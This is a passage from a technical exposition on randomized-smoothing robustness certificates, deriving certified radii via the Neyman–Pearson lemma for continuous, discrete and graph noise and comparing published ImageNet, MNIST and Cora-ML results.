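where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. The ratio falls steadily as z moves in the direction of δ and does not change when z moves at right angles to it. The outcomes with any one ratio therefore form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane, and a hyperplane has probability zero. Sliding it along δ takes the clean probability of the outcomes behind it continuously from 0 to 1, so some position gives exactly p. The worst-case classifier returns A on one side of that hyperplane and another label on the other, and there is no boundary region to split.

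The first worked example in Neyman and Pearson's paper is a special case of this problem. A statistician has n measurements from a normal distribution with known standard deviation and tests whether the mean is higher than supposed. If we treat the measurements as the coordinates of a single point, a higher mean shifts the distribution by the same amount in every coordinate. The boundary of the best rejection region is a hyperplane perpendicular to that shift, so the test rejects when the sample average is above a cut-off. Cohen and colleagues' Lemma 4 gives the same result for a shift in any direction.

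Neyman and Pearson worked out only the continuous case and called the discrete one "quite analogous". But with discrete outcomes, the probability of a threshold set jumps as the threshold changes, so the five-outcome example has threshold tests only at levels 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 1. A randomised test reaches the levels in between by rejecting an outcome on the boundary with a chosen probability. K. D. Tocher extended the theory in this direction in *Extension of the Neyman–Pearson Theory of Tests to Discontinuous Variates* (1950), which Lee and colleagues and Bojchevski and colleagues both cite. At level 0.20, the randomised test rejects outcome 3 one time in three. The greedy rule gives A to the other two-thirds of that outcome, so its partly labelled region is the randomised boundary of the test.

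Leaving out the randomisation can produce a false certificate. Suppose p = 0.86, so the level is 0.14. The largest threshold test within that level rejects only outcome 5 and has power 0.30, which would suggest that A keeps at least 0.70 of the vote at x′. But a classifier that always withholds A on outcome 5, and does so nine times out of ten on outcome 4, also gives A a clean vote of 0.86. A then keeps only 0.475 of the vote at x′ and loses its majority. A deterministic network could do the same if outcome 4 were a ratio region made up of many small outcomes. Lemma 3 avoids this mistake because it rounds the set that receives A downwards, which can only make the guarantee too cautious.

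Statisticians rarely use randomised tests in practice, because two people with the same data and the same test could reach opposite conclusions. This objection does not apply to certification, which uses the worst-case classifier only to set a lower bound on the vote and never runs it.

### The best test is the worst case

A statistician chooses a test with high power and knows how it works, but doesn't know which distribution produced the sample. In certification, both noise distributions are known, and the unknown is how the base classifier labels the noisy copies. The defender wants the classifier to have low power as a test between these distributions. A classifier that distinguishes noisy copies of x′ from noisy copies of x very well, and withholds A from the copies of x′, is the one that changes the prediction, so the most powerful test is the worst-case classifier.

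The lemma applies even if the base classifier was not designed as a test. If a network gives A 90% of the vote at x, then counting any other label as a rejection of the null hypothesis gives a test at level 0.10. The limit on the power of such tests is therefore also a limit on the share of the vote that other labels can receive at x′.

The significance level is also set differently. Neyman and Pearson left it to the investigator, who weighs how serious each of the two errors would be. A defender has to accept the level 1 − p that the network gives, and can lower it only by changing the network or the noise.

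### Many perturbed inputs

The lemma concerns two fixed distributions, whereas a certificate of radius R must cover every perturbed input within distance R of the original input. Each of these perturbed inputs gives a different alternative to the same null hypothesis.

Statisticians also often face several alternatives and must choose one test without knowing which alternative is true. Sometimes a single test is best against all of them. In Neyman and Pearson's first example, the same cut-off on the sample average is most powerful against every higher mean. The best rejection region for lower means is at the other end, so no single test is best if the mean could be higher or lower. In such cases, Neyman and Pearson needed a further principle to choose what they called a "good" region.

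A certificate avoids this difficulty. It must guarantee that A keeps its majority for every base classifier with vote probability p and at every x′ in the neighbourhood. Because the guarantee covers every combination of classifier and input, we can check each perturbed input separately, with a different worst-case classifier for each. Lee and colleagues therefore require the smallest value of ρ(p) over the neighbourhood to exceed one half. With two classes, this requirement is no stricter than necessary, because if ρ(p) is below one half at any x′, the worst-case classifier for that x′ has the observed vote and changes its prediction there.

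The lemma does not identify which x′ has the smallest ρ(p), and a neighbourhood usually contains far too many candidates to test individually. The symmetry of the noise often reduces them to a few cases. For Gaussian noise, ρ(p) depends on δ only through its length. Bojchevski and colleagues use noise that flips bits independently, with one probability for ones and another for zeros. Under this noise, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of bits at which both x′ and the noisy copy differ from x. The test then only has to distinguish two distributions of that number. Both are Poisson-binomial, meaning they describe the number of successes in independent trials whose success probabilities may differ. Their parameters depend only on how many bits the adversary adds and how many it deletes, so one calculation covers all perturbed inputs for which these two numbers are the same.

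### Whether greedy labelling is a separate result

Greedy labelling is the Neyman–Pearson lemma in constructive form, with Tocher's extension to cover discrete noise. Lee and colleagues prove the greedy rule from scratch, then remark that it "can be interpreted as a likelihood ratio testing", citing Tocher for a similar lemma. Bojchevski and colleagues start from the linear program and mention hypothesis testing as "another interpretation". Neither paper claims a new optimality principle.

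The constructive form is still useful because the lemma describes the shape of the best test for a given cut-off k, but someone who knows only p has to find the cut-off, the share of the boundary region and the resulting error rate. The greedy rule's running totals give all three. The linear program can also include facts about the base classifier beyond its vote at x, but each one adds a constraint, and ranking outcomes by a single ratio may then no longer be enough.

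## Certificates for uniform, Gaussian and other continuous noise

For continuous noise, the running totals of greedy labelling are integrals. With uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, these integrals reduce to short formulas for the certified radius.

### Uniform noise on a cube

Lee and colleagues start with noise that shifts each of the d input coordinates independently, by an amount drawn uniformly between −γ and γ. The noisy copies of x fill a cube of half-width γ centred on x, and those of x′ fill an equal cube centred on x′. The two cubes divide the space into four regions.

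| Region | Clean density | Perturbed density | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the cube around x | 1/(2γ)^d | 0 | infinite |
| In both cubes | 1/(2γ)^d | 1/(2γ)^d | 1 |
| Only in the cube around x′ | 0 | 1/(2γ)^d | 0 |
| In neither cube | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |

Let m be the clean probability of the region that lies only in the cube around x. As in one dimension, greedy labelling fills this region first and then the overlap, where the ratio is 1. Therefore ρ(p) = p − m when p > m, and ρ(p) = 0 otherwise.

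The size of m depends on the perturbation δ = x′ − x. A shift of δᵢ in coordinate i leaves a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/(2γ) of the cube's width in common, so

m = 1 − the product of (1 − |δᵢ|/(2γ)) over all coordinates,

provided no coordinate moves by more than 2γ. In ℓ1 distance the adversary has a total movement r to distribute, and it does most damage in a single coordinate. With γ = 1 and r = 0.8, moving one coordinate by 0.8 gives m = 0.4, while moving two coordinates by 0.4 each gives only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The worst case is therefore m = r/(2γ), and p − r/(2γ) stays above one half for every r below

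R = γ(2p − 1).

The radius does not depend on the number of coordinates, so for γ = 1 and p = 0.9 it is 0.8, as in the earlier example with a single number.

The dimension d greatly affects the certified radius in ℓ∞ distance, because the adversary can move every coordinate by r at once. The overlap is then (1 − r/(2γ))^d, and the radius is 2γ(1 − (1.5 − p)^(1/d)). With γ = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.8 for one coordinate but about 0.0013 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

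The ℓ1 radius cannot exceed γ, even with a unanimous vote, because when x′ is γ away from x along one axis, half of its noisy copies fall outside the cube around x. The vote at x gives no information about the labels outside that cube. Lee and colleagues therefore considered the radius inadequate and treated the uniform case as a warm-up.

### Gaussian noise

Under Gaussian noise, the ratio regions are hyperplanes perpendicular to δ and the worst-case classifier is a half-space, so the problem reduces to one dimension. Let s be the position of a noisy copy along δ, measured from x. For copies of x, s is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For copies of x′, the standard deviation is the same, but the mean is ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The worst-case classifier returns A when s is at most some cut-off c.

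Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The clean vote for A is Φ(c/σ), and setting it equal to p gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p). The perturbed vote is Φ((c − ‖δ‖)/σ), so

ρ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius that Cohen and colleagues obtained. This radius equals the cut-off c, so the class loses its majority under the worst-case classifier when x′ reaches that classifier's boundary.

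If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.282 and the radius is 0.641. A perturbation of length 0.4 leaves A with a vote of at least Φ(1.282 − 0.8), or about 0.685. The radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so a unanimous vote would require the base classifier to return A almost everywhere.

If a rival label is known to have clean probability at most q, the worst-case classifier gives that rival the outcomes furthest along δ. Its vote at x′ is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as

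‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With q = 1 − p, this is again the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). A smaller q can make the radius much larger. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the one-half test certifies a radius of 0.127, but if no rival has more than 0.1 of the vote, the radius is 0.384. Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem in the two-class form, but their certification algorithm sets q to 1 − p to avoid estimating a second probability.

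If a base classifier has two classes and a flat boundary, the Gaussian radius is the true distance to the nearest change of label. When the boundary is at distance D from x, a noisy copy of x stays on the same side with probability p = Φ(D/σ), so the certificate gives σΦ⁻¹(p) = D for every σ. Smoothing leaves this classifier unchanged, because a Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary always has more than half its probability on that side, so the smoothed prediction also flips just beyond D. The classifier is a half-space, and is the same as the worst-case classifier for a perturbation perpendicular to its boundary. The boundaries of a neural network are not flat, and its smoothed version may keep the same prediction well beyond the certified radius.

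### Laplace noise and a formula for all three

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/b) in each coordinate, with a sharp peak at the centre and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to certify robustness in ℓ1 distance, but their bound, which came from differential privacy, was loose. Teng, Lee and Yuan later derived the exact radius in *ℓ1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates* (2020).

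Consider a single coordinate that moves from 0 to r. To the left of 0, the likelihood ratio is e^(r/b) everywhere. Between 0 and r it falls steadily, and to the right of r it is e^(−r/b) everywhere. So although the noise is continuous, the regions at the two ends each have a single ratio and a positive probability. Greedy labelling again fills the line from the left up to a cut-off c. For p above one half, the clean probability up to c is 1 − ½e^(−c/b), and setting this equal to p gives

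c = b · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the resulting lower bound on the vote for any ℓ1 perturbation of length r. If r is at most c, the bound is 1 − e^(r/b)(1 − p). If r is larger, the bound is e^(−r/b)/(4(1 − p)). Both expressions equal one half at r = c, so the certified radius is c.

In all three cases the radius is the point at which the noise in one coordinate has accumulated probability p. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove this for ℓ1 distance when the noise coordinates are independent and each has a symmetric density whose logarithm is concave. Concavity ensures that the likelihood ratio never rises from left to right, so the worst-case classifier can always be a half-line ending at the point c where the unperturbed noise has accumulated probability p. When the input moves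 by c, the perturbed noise is centred at that point, and the half-line holds half of its probability.

The table gives the ℓ1 radius for each noise when its standard deviation is 0.5 in every coordinate.

| Vote probability p | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.173 | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 0.569 |
| 0.99 | 0.849 | 1.163 | 1.383 |
| 0.999 | 0.864 | 1.545 | 2.197 |

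Uniform noise does best when the vote is close, and Laplace noise does best when it is nearly unanimous. The comparison assumes the same p in every column, but a real network's vote also depends on the type of noise added to its input.

### Integrating the regions when there is no formula

For most noise distributions, the set of outcomes below a given likelihood ratio has a complicated shape, and integrating over it directly is infeasible for an image with thousands of coordinates. Yang and colleagues avoid direct integration with their level-set method, which divides the set into surfaces of equal density.

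Suppose the density depends only on the distance from the centre and falls as that distance grows. The surfaces of equal clean density are then spheres around x. Take the sphere of radius u, where the clean density is t. An outcome on it has a likelihood ratio of at most κ if its perturbed density is at least t/κ, which means that it lies within a certain distance w of x′. If the perturbation has length r and θ is the angle at x between the outcome and the perturbation, the condition is

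cos θ ≥ (u² + r² − w²)/(2ur).

The outcomes that satisfy this condition form a cap on the sphere, and a standard formula gives the share of the sphere that the cap covers. Averaging this share over the random distance u gives the clean probability of the whole low-ratio set, so the calculation needs only a one-dimensional integral instead of one over thousands of dimensions. The same calculation on spheres around x′ gives the set's perturbed probability.

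Yang and colleagues use these two probabilities to build a table of radii in advance:

1. Choose a radius r.
2. Adjust κ by binary search until the low-ratio set has perturbed probability one half.
3. Compute the clean probability of that set. One minus this value is the threshold probability for r, because the worst-case classifier withholds A on exactly this set.
4. Repeat for a grid of radii.

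To certify an input, the program looks up the largest radius whose threshold probability is below p. As a check, for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.641, the search ends at κ = 0.44, where the low-ratio set is the half-space beyond x′. This half-space has clean probability 0.1, so the threshold is 0.9, which matches the formula.

The level-set method gives the exact Neyman–Pearson bound, but only for densities with enough symmetry, such as those whose level surfaces are spheres or cubes. For other densities, Yang and colleagues give a differential method, which generalises an earlier proof of the Gaussian radius based on how fast the vote can change. The method finds the greatest rate, G(v), at which the share v of votes against A can grow per unit of distance. The certified radius is at least the integral of 1/G(v) from v = 1 − p to v = ½.

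One example is noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), where ‖z‖∞ is the largest coordinate in absolute value. A tiny move along one axis changes the density only where that axis holds the largest coordinate. In half of those cases, a share 1/(2d) of all outcomes, the density rises at a relative rate of 1/λ. The votes against A can grow at a rate of at most 1/(2dλ), which gives an ℓ1 radius of 2dλ(p − ½). The factor d reflects the size of the noise, whose largest coordinate averages dλ in absolute value. Uniform noise on a cube of half-width dλ gives the same radius.

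The differential method is exact for infinitesimal perturbations but can underestimate the certifiable radius for larger ones. Where both methods apply, Yang and colleagues found almost identical radii at the dimensions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

### Matching the noise to the distance

Suppose the noise is uniform over some shape of volume 1. When the input moves a short way, the shape moves with it, and the share of clean probability lost is the length of the move times the size of the shape's shadow in that direction. The adversary chooses the permitted direction with the greatest loss, so a good shape for a given distance keeps that loss small. In two dimensions, we can calculate the greatest loss per unit of distance for three shapes of area 1.

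| Noise spread evenly over | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| A disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| A diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In two dimensions, the best noise shape is a square for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a diamond for ℓ∞. The best noise need not have the same shape as the adversary's neighbourhood, which for ℓ1 is a diamond. Yang and colleagues identify the optimal shapes in any dimension as Wulff crystals, the forms that minimise a crystal's surface energy. The Wulff crystal is a cube for ℓ1 and a ball for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ it is a rhombic dodecahedron in three dimensions and a complicated polytope in higher ones. This polytope is hard to sample from, but a ball comes close to it.

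The result extends to densities that fade gradually, provided the densities being compared have regions of equal volume above each height. The theorem covers only predictions whose vote is barely above one half, not the confident predictions for which Laplace noise gave larger radii than uniform noise in the table above.

Their experiments nevertheless favour the cube for ℓ1 distance. They trained networks at a matched range of noise variances and took the best network for each radius. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 55% of test images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 48% for Laplace noise. The figures were 42% and 26% at radius 2, and 25% and 14% at radius 4. Training the network to give similar outputs on clean and noisy images raised the uniform results to 60%, 48% and 39%. The cap that concerned Lee and colleagues was less of an obstacle than it seemed, because the cube can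 be made wider, though certifying a radius of 4 requires γ above 4 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

For ℓ2 distance, the other spherical noises tested performed about as well as Gaussian noise, but never better. For ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10, spherical noise performed better than cubic or diamond-shaped noise, but the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as the dimension grows, whatever noise is used.

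The adversary must also produce a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* uses this constraint to derive larger ℓ1 certificates for the same classifier and noise. With uniform noise, for example, an ℓ1 perturbation of length 1.5 cannot be confined to one pixel, so the adversary does best by moving one pixel by 1 and another by 0.5. For γ = 2, this lowers the lost probability from 0.375 to 0.344 and the vote needed for a certificate from 0.875 to 0.844.

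*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher ℓ1 figures on ImageNet, with 70.5% at radius 0.5 and 48.1% at radius 3. But its method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network and summarises the result with a fitted distribution. The figures therefore depend on how accurate those approximations are, and are not directly comparable with those from certificates that treat the network as a black box.

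### Gaussian certificates on ImageNet, 2019 to 2026

Because the Gaussian radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images on which the correct label's vote exceeds Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5, the vote must exceed 97.7% with σ = 0.25, 84.1% with σ = 0.5, and 69.1% with σ = 1. More noise lowers this threshold but makes the images harder to recognise.

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on a sample of 500 ImageNet test images, using σ = 0.25 and a ResNet-50 they had trained on noisy images. Certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. With σ = 1, accuracy without an adversary fell to 44%.

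The formula has not changed since. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the Gaussian closed form and refers to Yang and colleagues' recipe for other types of noise. Certified accuracy has risen because base classifiers have become much better at labelling noisy images.

The largest documented improvement came from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which put a denoiser in front of an ordinary image classifier and treated the pair as the base classifier. The certificate applies to the pair without adjustment. Denoisers had been used this way for two years, but Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Both the diffusion model and the classifier were off the shelf and needed no further training. Together they reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 percentage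 points above the best earlier result by any method and 30 above earlier smoothing with a denoiser.

The improvement requires more computing time. In the ImageNet timings of *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), the method of Carlini and colleagues takes about 8.5 times as long as ordinary smoothing. DensePure, another diffusion-based method from 2022, takes about 12 times as long, but its certified accuracy is roughly 13 points higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method at both radii compared.

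Work in 2025 tried to reduce the base classifier's remaining errors and the computation it needs. A one-step denoiser estimates the noise in a picture and subtracts it, so any error in the estimate stays in the picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that denoised CIFAR-10 images end up further from the originals as σ grows. They then searched for the noise samples whose denoising errors most disrupt classification and trained the classifier on those. They claim new best results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to denoise and label in one pass. They report ImageNet gains over diffusion-based methods of 5.3% on average and up to 11.6% at larger radii, with 85 times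 less computation at inference.

Such claims are hard to rank because papers report different results for the same baseline. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, re-ran the method of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet and obtained 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with the 71% originally reported. They tested no noise level below σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, which probably explains much of the gap. On CIFAR-10, they also tested σ = 0.25, which gave 57.0% at this radius, compared with 49.5% for σ = 0.5.

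| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1 | ℓ2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best noise for each radius | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues' method re-run, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues' method re-run, σ = 1 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen for each image | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

The zero at radius 2 is an effect of sampling. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is only about 1.6 even when all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label. A single σ therefore cannot work well at all radii, and Sun and colleagues let it vary from image to image.

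The likelihood-ratio argument allows σ to vary only a little between inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so Gaussian noise has a length close to 27.7 with σ = 0.5 and close to 30.5 with σ = 0.55. The length varies by only about 0.4 from sample to sample, so it distinguishes the two noises almost without error. This makes ρ(p) nearly zero even if x′ hardly differs from x. Sun and colleagues therefore require σ to stay constant throughout the certified neighbourhood. A second smoothed classifier selects σ, and its certificate guarantees that the selection does not change nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii.

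The adaptive scheme's reported ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are relative to an earlier method that also adapts the noise. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than the adaptive scheme. The scheme scores about four points lower than σ = 0.5 at the two smaller radii, but the same classifier can still certify 17% of images at radius 2.

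## Certificates for discrete inputs such as bits, pixels and graphs

With discrete noise, greedy labelling needs sums instead of integrals, but the sums can have too many terms to list. An ImageNet photograph cropped to 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each at one of 256 levels, so the number of possible noisy copies has more than 362,000 digits. Combinatorics gives the number of copies in each ratio region without listing them.

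### Counting outcomes by changed coordinates

Lee and colleagues use noise that perturbs each coordinate independently. A coordinate keeps its value with probability α and changes to each of its K other possible values with probability β = (1 − α)/K. K is 1 for a bit and 255 for an 8-bit colour value.

Suppose x and x′ differ in r of their d coordinates. The noise is symmetric across positions and values, so ρ(p) depends only on r, and one calculation covers every perturbed input at ℓ0 distance r. If an outcome differs from x in u coordinates and from x′ in v coordinates, its clean probability is α^(d−u)β^u and its perturbed probability is α^(d−v)β^v. Outcomes with the same u and v have the same likelihood ratio, (α/β)^(v−u), so they form a ratio region. There are at most (d + 1)² regions.

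To count the outcomes in a region, let i be the number of changed coordinates among the d − r on which x and x′ agree. Among the r on which they differ, the outcome matches x in a places, x′ in b places and neither in j places. Then u = i + b + j and v = i + a + j, so u, v and i determine the other three numbers. The size of the region is

the sum over i of C(d − r, i) · K^i · r!/(a! b! j!) · (K − 1)^j,

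where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Multiplying this count by the probability of a single outcome gives the probability of the region.

For three bits, with x = 000, x′ = 100 and α = 0.8, the regions are as follows.

| Outcomes | u | v | Clean probability | Perturbed probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.128 | 4 |
| 010, 001 | 1 | 2 | 0.256 | 0.064 | 4 |
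| 011 | 2 | 3 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.512 | 1/4 |
| 110, 101 | 2 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.256 | 1/4 |
| 111 | 3 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 1/4 |

Lee and colleagues' Algorithm 1 finds the threshold probability the same way as in the five-outcome example. It adds regions in greedy order until their total probability under the perturbed input is exactly one half, then returns their total probability under the clean input.

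In the three-bit case, the regions with ratio 4 have a perturbed total of 0.2 and a clean total of 0.8. The remaining 0.3 of perturbed probability comes from outcome 100, which adds 0.3/4 = 0.075 of clean probability, so the threshold probability is 0.8 + 0.075 = 0.875. The certified radius of an input is the largest r whose threshold is below the input's vote probability.

### Exact integers and four days of computing

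On a full-sized image, the counts are very large and the individual probabilities very small. With α = 0.2, the chance that noise leaves an ImageNet picture unchanged is about 10^−105,214, while ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent positive values below about 10^−324. Logarithms would avoid the underflow, but Lee and colleagues reject them because they would introduce rounding error that cannot be controlled, so the certificate would no longer be a proof.

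They choose α as a multiple of 0.01, so 100Kα and 100Kβ are integers. Every probability is then an integer divided by (100K)^d, and languages such as Python can handle integers of any length. The program uses a binary search instead of the one awkward division, which occurs in the region that it splits, and rounds the final threshold up at the twentieth decimal place. Rounding up is safe because a slightly high threshold can only cause the program to withhold a certificate.

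For ImageNet, the calculation took about four days for each combination of α and r, but for MNIST it took less than a second. One run per combination is enough for every network and every image of that size.

### Coordinates that agree cancel out

The three-bit table has six regions but only two likelihood ratios, and the first bit alone determines which one applies. Bojchevski and colleagues used this to build a much faster method. On a coordinate where x and x′ agree, the noise has the same distribution for both inputs, so the coordinate contributes the same factor to the clean and perturbed probabilities. That factor cancels in the ratio, which therefore depends only on the r coordinates where the inputs differ.

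For bits that flip with probability f, let q be the number of these r coordinates on which the outcome differs from x. There are r + 1 regions, one for each q from 0 to r, with

clean probability C(r, q) f^q (1 − f)^(r−q),

perturbed probability C(r, q) (1 − f)^q f^(r−q),

likelihood ratio ((1 − f)/f)^(r−2q).

If f is below one half, the ratio falls as q rises, so the regions are already in greedy order. With f = 0.2, the threshold probabilities are as follows.

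| Changed bits | Regions labelled A in full | Clean total | Perturbed total | Clean probability from the next region | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q = 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3/4 = 0.075 | 0.875 |
| 2 | q = 0, 1 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14/16 = 0.00875 | 0.96875 |
| 3 | q = 0, 1, 2 | 0.992 | 0.488 | 0.012/64 = 0.0001875 | 0.9921875 |

A vote probability of 0.97 certifies the prediction against two changed bits but not three, because the worst-case vote is 0.52 after two changes and 0.40 after three. These values are the same whether the input has three bits or three million.

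With more than two possible values, an outcome can also match neither input on a coordinate where they differ. Such a value has probability β under either input, so this factor also cancels in the likelihood ratio. The ratio depends only on how many more coordinates match x than match x′, a number between −r and r, so there are 2r + 1 regions. Bojchevski and colleagues matched the ImageNet certificates of Lee and colleagues with a calculation that took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days.

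### Results on images in 2019

Lee and colleagues tested their certificate on MNIST digits, with every pixel rounded to black or white. They used α = 0.8, so the thresholds in the table above apply. For comparison, they certified the same network with the Gaussian formula. This is possible because adding Gaussian noise to a bit and then rounding at 0.5 flips the bit with a fixed probability, which is 0.2 for σ ≈ 0.594. A change of r bits has ℓ2 length √r, so the Gaussian threshold is Φ(√r/σ).

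| Changed pixels | Discrete threshold | Certified accuracy | Gaussian threshold | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 92.1% | 0.954 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 0.969 | 77.4% | 0.991 | 55.7% |
| 3 | 0.992 | 53.9% | 0.998 | 27.2% |
| 4 | 0.993 | 52.4% | 0.9996 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 0.997 | 35.7% | 0.9999 | 2.1% |

For the same network and votes, the mean certified radius was 3.456 pixels with the discrete certificate and 1.799 with the Gaussian one. The Gaussian certificate allows for classifiers that use the exact noisy values before rounding and could tell a pixel at 0.51 from one at 1.4. The network receives only the rounded bits. The discrete certificate takes its minimum over the smaller set of classifiers that use only those bits, so its bound on the vote cannot be lower. If anything, the comparison favoured the Gaussian certificate, because Lee and colleagues chose α to maximise the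 Gaussian mean radius on separate validation images. A second network, trained and certified with unrounded Gaussian noise, reached a mean radius of 2.378.

Certified accuracy barely drops between three and four changed pixels because the thresholds are nearly equal, at 0.9922 and 0.9928. For six pixels, the Gaussian formula certifies nothing because it requires a vote above 0.99998, and 100,000 noisy copies cannot establish more than about 0.99993 even if all receive the same label. The discrete figures also understate robustness, since an exhaustive search over two-pixel changes found 92.6% of digits safe.

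On ImageNet, the discrete certificate gave a certified accuracy of 53.8% for one changed coordinate, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise. For seven changed coordinates, it gave 17.6%, compared with 13.8%. A coordinate is a single colour value, so seven coordinates amount to less than three full pixels. Each figure is the best over several noise levels, and no single level did well for every number of changes. With α = 0.4, the classifier had 65.0% accuracy without an adversary and 53.8% certified accuracy for one change, but it could not certify any image for more than three. With α = 0.2, it still certified 17.6% of images for seven changes, but its accuracy without an adversary fell to 52.4%.

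### Separate flip rates for ones and zeros

A graph with n nodes can be written as a table of n² bits, where a one marks a link between two nodes. A graph neural network labels each node from its own attributes and those of linked nodes. In Cora-ML, the citation network that Bojchevski and colleagues used, 2,810 papers have 7,981 links, about 0.1% of those possible. Flipping every bit with probability 0.01 would add roughly 79,000 random links, or 28 per paper, far more than the six real links the average paper has. Yet even this flip probability is too low for a useful certificate, because certifying a single changed bit would require a vote above 0.995.

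They solve this by flipping ones to zero with probability p₋ and zeros to one with a much smaller probability p₊. The adversary's budget also has two parts, r_d ones to delete and r_a zeros to turn into ones. Again let q be the number of changed coordinates on which an outcome differs from x. Each coordinate contributes to q with the following probabilities.

| Adversary's change | Noise around the clean input | Noise around the perturbed input |
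|---|---|---|
| Deletes a one | p₋ | 1 − p₊ |
| Adds a one | p₊ | 1 − p₋ |

This is the Poisson-binomial case mentioned earlier. Adding up every way to choose q coordinates would take too long, but a recursion gives the probability in a number of steps proportional to q(r_a + r_d). The likelihood ratio is

(p₊/(1 − p₋))^(q−r_d) · (p₋/(1 − p₊))^(q−r_a),

which still depends on q alone, so there are r_a + r_d + 1 regions.

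With p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6, one deletion and one addition, the clean probabilities for q = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.396, 0.598 and 0.006, and the perturbed probabilities are the same numbers in reverse. The clean-to-perturbed ratios are 66, 1 and 1/66. The greedy rule takes all of q = 0, which adds 0.006 to the perturbed vote, and then 0.494 from q = 1 to reach 0.5, so the threshold is 0.396 + 0.494 = 0.89. One deletion alone has a threshold of only 0.697, because the noise removes ones so often that the adversary's deletion is hard to detect. One addition alone has a threshold of 0.825.

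The ratio falls with q when p₊ + p₋ is below 1, and the greedy order reverses when the sum exceeds 1. When the sum is exactly 1, every ratio is 1 and no perturbation can change the vote. This certificate is useless because each noisy bit is then 1 with probability p₊ whatever its original value, so the noisy copies contain no information about the input.

### How robust the graph networks were

Bojchevski and colleagues first certified robustness to changes in the papers' attributes. Each paper has 2,879 bits that record which words occur in its abstract. The adversary could alter bits anywhere in the graph, including those of neighbouring papers. The table gives the average certified radius for a standard graph convolutional network.

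| p₊ | p₋ | Deleted bits | Added bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row uses noise that only deletes bits, and the greedy rule explains why it certifies far more deletions than additions. If the adversary adds r_a bits, a noisy copy of x′ can coincide with a noisy copy of x only if the noise deletes all of them, so ρ(p) = p · 0.8^(r_a). With four additions, this is at most 0.41, even for a unanimous vote. For r_d deletions, ρ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)/0.8^(r_d), which stays at 1 for a unanimous vote regardless of r_d, and a vote of 0.99 certifies 17 deletions.

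Deletion certificates are useful even when attackers are more likely to add links than delete them. If an attacker has already added links to the observed graph, deleting those links recovers the original graph. A certificate that covers that many deletions therefore guarantees that the smoothed classifier would give the original the same label.

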